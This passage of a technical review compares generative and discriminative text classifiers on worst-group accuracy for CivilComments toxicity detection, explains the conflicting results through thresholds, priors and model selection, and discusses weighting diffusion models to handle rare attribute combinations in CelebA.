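The threshold also affects which group is worst. In *WILDS*, a classifier with ordinary training did worst on toxic comments that mention less common religions, getting 57.4% of them right. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports that a simple word-count classifier with class-balanced training did worst on harmless comments that mention Black identity, getting 44.0% right. Wrongly flagging such comments is the bias that the benchmark is meant to detect. Missing toxic comments can have the same cause, but it can also happen because the filter flags too few comments overall. Kasa and colleagues don't report which group was worst for each model.

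### Opposite results on the same dataset

The two studies contradict each other most directly about where to put the label. Li and colleagues also compared label-first and label-last models with the same architecture on CivilComments.

| Study and model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, label first | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| 2025, label last | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| 2026, label first, 30.3 million parameters | 89.7% | 27.1% |
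| 2026, label last, 30.3 million parameters | 91.6% | 52.9% |

Putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy by 26.0 points in 2025 and lowered it by 25.8 points in 2026. The label-first models are similar in size, at 42 million and 30.3 million parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the opposite results.

Model selection is a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues selected models by class-balanced accuracy, and Kasa and colleagues by weighted F1. A filter that labels 80% of each class correctly has a weighted F1 of 0.831, slightly below that of a filter that never labels a comment toxic. Yet the first filter's class-balanced accuracy is 80%, and the second's is 50%. Selecting by weighted F1 therefore gives little reason to keep a model that catches most toxic comments but raises more false alarms.

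The models' priors also differ, because Li and colleagues' label-first model treats toxic and harmless comments as equally common, while their ordinary discriminative model learns that toxic ones are rare. This difference favors the generative model on toxic comments and hurts its average accuracy, as in their results. Class balancing removes much of the difference and brought their discriminative encoder within 3.3 points of the generative model on the worst group.

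Kasa and colleagues also say their label-first rule assumes equal priors, so the prior alone doesn't explain why their models seem to miss so many toxic comments. The language model may predict words less well after the toxic label because it has seen about eight times as many harmless comments. If this lowers the log-probability by 0.03 per word, the log-probability of a 100-word comment under the toxic label falls by 3, which is more than the 2.1 that including the true prior would subtract.

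The groups may also differ. *WILDS* merges several small identity groups into "LGBTQ" and "other religions", while Kasa and colleagues list "homosexual gay or lesbian" and "jewish" separately. With 16 groups, one small or difficult group can determine worst-group accuracy. Even the merged group for other religions has only 520 toxic comments in the test set, so its accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points.

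The discriminative model also scored low in the 2026 setup. Pre-trained BERT reached 44.8% on the worst group, compared with 56.0% for DistilBERT in *WILDS* and 61.3% for BERT in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. The worst-group figures from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

The 2025 generative model did better on the worst group but had 11.9 points lower average accuracy, a pattern that a lower threshold would produce. The 2026 generative model was worse on both measures. Its threshold may have been too high even for average accuracy, or it may have been a weaker classifier at any threshold. Comparing methods over the whole range of trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy, as Seo and Han recommend, would distinguish these possibilities.

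Kasa and colleagues attribute the pseudo-generative models' better results to predicting the label in a single pass after reading the text. BERT also classifies in a single pass, so this can't explain why the pseudo-generative models beat it. In Li and colleagues' matched comparison, adding text prediction made practically no difference. Kasa and colleagues didn't include a GPT-2 trained only to predict labels, so their comparison can't separate the effect of text prediction from that of architecture. The pseudo-generative models' advantage over the label-first model may partly reflect the amount of data. Kasa and colleagues' 2025 study found that the label-last version did better with large training sets, and CivilComments is larger than any dataset in that study.

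### Diffusion models and rare combinations

None of these experiments used a diffusion model, the type of generative classifier that did best on images. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, November 2026) examines how diffusion models learn spurious correlations, but it studies generation and does not use the model as a classifier.

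Their models receive both a label and other attributes, for instance "blond" and "man". When a combination is rare in the training data, the model has few examples to learn from and may generate distorted samples. In principle, weighting the training examples can correct this. Each example's weight is the overall frequency of its label divided by the label's frequency among examples with the same other attributes. In the CelebA training data, about 14.9% of people are blond but only 2.0% of men are, so a blond man would get a weight of about 7.

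Sakurai and Yamanishi apply these weights by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training a new one. The original model predicts the noise in a sample, and the fine-tuned model learns to predict that estimate plus the weight times its error. The theory guarantees an improvement only if the weights stay below 2, so they cap the weights at 1.9. This cap makes the correction much smaller than the ideal one for strong correlations like the one in CelebA.

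They tested the method on two artificial datasets by generating samples for rare combinations and measuring their distance from the true distribution. The table gives median distances, and lower is better.

| Training method | Simple clusters | Ten-dimensional spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Ordinary training with guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| New model trained with weights | 0.698 | 3.770 |
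| Fine-tuning | 0.719 | 3.661 |

Guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the label and attributes during generation, more than doubled the distance on the simple clusters. Sakurai and Yamanishi think it pulled samples towards the common combinations. Without guidance, ordinary training did almost as well on these clusters as the corrected methods. So the harm from a rare combination depended on both the data and the sampling method.

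They also used generated examples to retrain a discriminative toxicity classifier on Jigsaw comments. Among comments that mention Black identity, the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged fell from 10.8% to 7.4%, but the share of toxic comments caught also fell, from 46.5% to 40.3%. Raising the classifier's threshold would have a similar effect, and the result comes from a single run.

These distortions arise because some combinations are rare and the model learns them badly. A diffusion classifier like the one in Li and colleagues' study has another problem. It receives only the label, so the scarcity of blond men is part of the distribution p(x|blond) it is supposed to learn, and even a perfect model would use gender as evidence about hair color. A generative classifier relied on the blue patch in the Chroma-VAE experiment for the same reason.

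A model that receives both the label and the attribute could avoid this problem. One could compute p(x|y, man) and p(x|y, woman) separately and average them with the same proportions for both hair colors, instead of the proportions in the training data. Gender alone would then no longer favor either label. Like group DRO, this requires knowing the shortcut and labeling it in the training data, and it works only if the model has learned the rare combinations of hair color and gender well.
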